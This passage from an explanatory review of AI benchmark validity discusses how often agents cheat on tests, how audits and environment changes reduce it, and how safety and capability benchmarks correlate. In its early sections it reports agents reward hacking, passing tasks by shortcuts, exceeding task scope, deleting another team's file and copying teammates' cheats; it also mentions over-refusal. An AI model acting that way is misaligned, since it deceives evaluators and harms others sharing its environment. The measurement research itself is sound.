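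The Frontier Science figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers present it as the effect of removing access to the answer, but it is the difference in average score between traces that closely match the source paper (0.850) and the rest (0.403). An agent that works out the right solution independently will tend to match the paper too, so some of the gap may reflect better work rather than copying.

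### Why differences between models matter

If every model took the same shortcuts equally often, scores would be too high but the ranking could survive. Let s be the share of tasks a model solves properly, and c the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by a shortcut. Then

score = s + (1 − s) × c

Suppose model A properly solves 50% of tasks and model B 40%. If each also passes half of its remaining tasks by a shortcut, they score 75% and 70%, and A still leads. But if A uses the shortcut on only 1% of its remaining tasks and B still uses it on half, A scores 50.5% and B 70%, so the weaker model leads by almost 20 points.

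Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

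These rates can't serve as values of c for other benchmarks. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than earning undeserved points. It includes, for example, an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file another team was using. Cheating rates also depend on the task. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside a task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports the institute's July results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. Attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and all three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models. But in Gray Swan's scenarios, a newer OpenAI model had the lowest rate.

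*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. A low cheating rate among single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of cheating on a benchmark for teams.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of one cybersecurity benchmark, reports that 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Such unequal inflation can change a ranking. However, each model attempted only 23 tasks under each set of instructions, so a single task accounted for more than four percentage points.

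### Closing the routes

Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In the same audit, the strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more after being told not to. Changing the test environment is safer because it does not depend on the model following instructions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks that agents completed. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a benchmark that seems secure may not remain so when its tasks change. Shao and colleagues recommend another audit after any change to the tasks, agents or scoring.

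New tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal a shortcut, because they can share the features it relies on. An agent's harness is the software that gives its language model instructions, memory and tools. Developers can have another AI rewrite the harness repeatedly to raise a benchmark score. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness improved this way on programming tasks that had not been used to improve it. When they changed only the formatting of the tasks and the order of fields in the tools' output, its gain over the original harness fell from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. Their method, which tests each new harness against such changes, produced one whose gain fell only from 11.43 to 10.48 points. The test had only 21 tasks, so a few runs could account for much of the difference.

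## 2025–2026: checking benchmarks against other measurements

Audits look for shortcuts within a single benchmark, but researchers can also compare a benchmark's scores with other measurements of the same models. A reasoning test, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order as other reasoning tests do. Psychologists developed this approach in the 1950s because they cannot observe traits such as anxiety directly. Since 2025, AI researchers have applied it to large collections of benchmarks.

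### Four kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more, because something else, such as ambition, could explain the correlation. The claim would have more support if high scorers also seemed tense to people who know them and if the scores agreed with an established anxiety scale. If the scores also had almost no relation to career goals, ambition would be an unlikely explanation.

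Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover everything it is meant to measure. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that searches about 70,000 benchmark items. In a search for items on writing Python functions, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A high "coding" score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of skill in Go.

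A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct. Diddee and colleagues found that models near the top on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank almost at the bottom on items about Hinduism from another benchmark, HellaSwag. Those items had a different format, and one was about how to study the religion rather than facts about it. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, when two tests disagree, either test may be flawed, or the two may not measure the same construct.

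Discriminant validity requires tests of different constructs to give different results. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a social intelligence test that failed this requirement. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared two measures of calibration across chat models. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so it ranked models almost exactly as accuracy did. Root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, so it measured something more distinct.

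Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome that matters outside the test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to complete more customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models. Strictly, this is concurrent validity, because the researchers did not wait for a later outcome. The customers were simulated, so the result is only indirect evidence about real use.

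### A review of 445 benchmarks

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues reported how often benchmark designers provide such evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark's construct, task, metric and claims.

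About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. Just over half of the papers (53%) presented some evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar constructs. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

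The 53% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their design reflected what users wanted. The percentages are approximate, since agreement on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the construct they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any reused data. They also recommend checking whether models have trained on the items, using statistical tests, analysing errors, and justifying the claim that the benchmark measures its construct.

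Benchmarks that reuse exams may contain unrepresentative items. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. A score can also depend on how well a model produces the required answer format. About 21% of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but want more evidence that it tests logical reasoning.

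### A small correlation table

Suppose five models take two reasoning tests and three bias tests. The table gives their ranks, with 1 the best.

| Model | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Bias 1 | Bias 2 | Bias 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d₁ to d_n are the differences between the n models' ranks on two tests, it is

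ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + d_n²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

On Reasoning 1 and Bias 1, only models B and C have different ranks, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The same calculation for every pair gives this table:

| | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Bias 1 | Bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 2 | 0.9 | | | |
| Bias 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | | |
| Bias 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | |
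| Bias 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two reasoning tests agree with each other, and so do Bias 2 and Bias 3. Bias 1 has an average correlation of 0.8 with the reasoning tests and 0.2 with the other bias tests. The difference, 0.6, suggests that Bias 1 is mislabeled.

### Which groups of benchmarks hold together

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's designers claimed it measured, using categories from HELM, an earlier benchmark collection, where available. Seventeen benchmarks fell into four capability groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 into seven safety groups, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests.

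The researchers then left out eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Checking for this gap is similar to testing whether a gene-prediction metric can distinguish good predictions from useless ones. On the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. For example, the instructions for bAbI required one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 sampled items needed two words, and 47 models got none of those 52 right.

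Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, correlations between tests of the same capability were consistently positive. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other tests in their own group. A word such as "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these tests are badly made.

The capability groups were hard to tell apart, however. Apart from summarisation, tests with different labels often agreed as closely as tests with the same label. The researchers checked this with models' answers to individual questions, using a standard formula from educational testing:

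P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

For each pair of benchmarks, they gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, then a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured how much using separate abilities improved the prediction of answers they had set aside. They used AUC, the probability that a right answer receives a higher prediction than a wrong one.

Estimating separate abilities for the two tests in a pair improved AUC by an average of 0.016 when both were reasoning tests, and by 0.011 when one was a reasoning test and the other a knowledge test. A "reasoning" score may therefore contain little information that a knowledge test does not. Among pairs of tests with the same label, the average improvement was 0.032 for safety tests and 0.012 for capability tests.

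The improvement of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, is weaker evidence of two separate constructs than it appears. Models that did well on one usually did badly on the other, and a single tendency to decline requests could produce this pattern. One shared ability cannot represent scores that move in opposite directions unless researchers first reverse one set.

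### When the format matters more than the construct

Campbell and Fiske warned that tests can agree because they use the same method. In one early study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Desai and colleagues found the same problem in bias benchmarks. A benchmark's gender and race scores agreed more closely with each other than with those from other benchmarks. They also report that agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used a language model as a judge than by whether both measured the same construct. That comparison is less convincing, because almost all the refusal tests used such a judge and the reasoning tests did not. The best evidence is one multiple-choice refusal test, whose model rankings were closer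 to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ contains questions that invite stereotyped answers. For example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly.

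Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average correlation, in absolute value, was 0.15 higher for the reasoning tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

The bias tests often disagree with one another, so a low average correlation with them is not unusual. The result is good evidence that reasoning affects BBQ accuracy, but not that the other bias tests measure bias well.

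Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and scores them on how much their predictions differ by race and gender. These scores were more closely related to knowledge than to other bias tests, by 0.14. Models that know more about real inequalities may reproduce them in their predictions and so score worse. In contrast, the over-refusal test OR-Bench was much more closely related to its own group than to any capability group tested.

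### Do safety scores rise with capability?

In 2024, Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present gains in general capability as progress on safety. To test how easily benchmarks allow this, they combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, with weights chosen to make that score vary most among the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then measured its rank correlation with safety scores, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

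| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the passage gives enough information | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when it does not | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
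| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Many safety scores rose with capability, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model. Other scores fell as capability rose. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability. The two BBQ results suggest that the link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning comes mainly from the clear questions.

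More recent tests of behaviour have found that more capable models behave little or no better. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about applying human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model tested but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

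Wang and colleagues examined safety benchmarks for agents and found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. One, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score, 0.89. But a model can score well either by refusing harmful tasks or by failing at them, so some of Llama's apparent safety may be lack of skill.

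Another, R-Judge, asks models whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision and recall in the same way as the F-score for 3D shapes. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a trivial predictor that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The correlation with capability also depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records correctly identified correlated at only 0.16.

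Some tests did agree with each other. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports them as measures of compliance, but not of safety in general. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

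### What correlations can miss

Two tests may agree simply because some models are better at almost everything, which complicates all these comparisons. Scores on many benchmarks can be predicted from scores on others. When *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks.

Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between two tests, and a and b are their correlations with general capability, it is

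partial correlation = (r − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability. Controlling for general capability reduces the correlation between the tests to (0.80 − 0.7225) ÷ (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment but suggest it for future work. Because reasoning is part of general capability, the adjustment can also remove some of the correlation that comes from reasoning itself.

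Shared training data can also make benchmarks agree. If some models have trained on leaked questions from two benchmarks, they will do well on both, whatever the questions measure. Desai and colleagues allowed for similarities within families of related models when they estimated uncertainty, but this does not account for leaked questions that several companies collected from the web.

Benchmarks may also share a shortcut. SNLI and MultiNLI both contained cues to the answer in the hypothesis, so they could have ranked models similarly even if neither had measured inference. Audits that withhold the premise can reveal such a shortcut, which correlations between the benchmarks cannot do. Models' answers to individual questions would also help, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish them routinely. OpenEval, an archive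 from the same team, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

Small samples of models can produce correlations by chance. Wang and colleagues first compared AgentHarm with R-Judge on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The comparison of 56 benchmarks is less vulnerable to chance correlations because it used 53 models and gave similar results for older and newer ones.

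### Does a useful score need a defined construct?

One answer is that a benchmark only needs to predict how a system will perform. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a block-arranging test is useful to an employer if it predicts how well workers do the job, even though the employer doesn't care whether they can arrange blocks. Nguyen likewise treats benchmarks as stand-ins that need to resemble real use closely enough to predict a system's performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that the conditions for predicting a model's performance on new, randomly sampled data are well established.

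The opposing answer is that designers first need to define what they want to measure. Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued this in 2025, and Branford and Kraft (2026) summarise the argument in *The Benchmark Trap*. A software engineer may want to know whether a model's mathematics is accurate enough for a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its mathematical ability with a person's. Nobody can check whether a test measures "mathematical ability" until its designers choose one meaning of the term.

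Cronbach and Meehl give a more practical reason to care about constructs. People often need predictions about new situations, where nobody has measured a correlation. The pneumonia network that did badly at new hospitals shows the danger of relying on a correlation measured elsewhere. Knowing that a score predicts well is enough when the intended use closely resembles the conditions in which someone has checked it. For other uses, people also need to know why it predicts well.

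According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), designers rarely compare benchmark scores with the results of real use. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on more practical tasks, and whether they add anything to measures of general capability. Wang and colleagues found that three agent-safety scores did not detectably improve predictions of task success beyond knowledge tests. With about 19 models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

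A definition can start out incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. The readings proved more consistent than touch, and a theory of heat later explained why the thermometer worked. Benchmark designers could similarly begin with a working definition of reasoning or safety and revise it as they learn which measurements agree.
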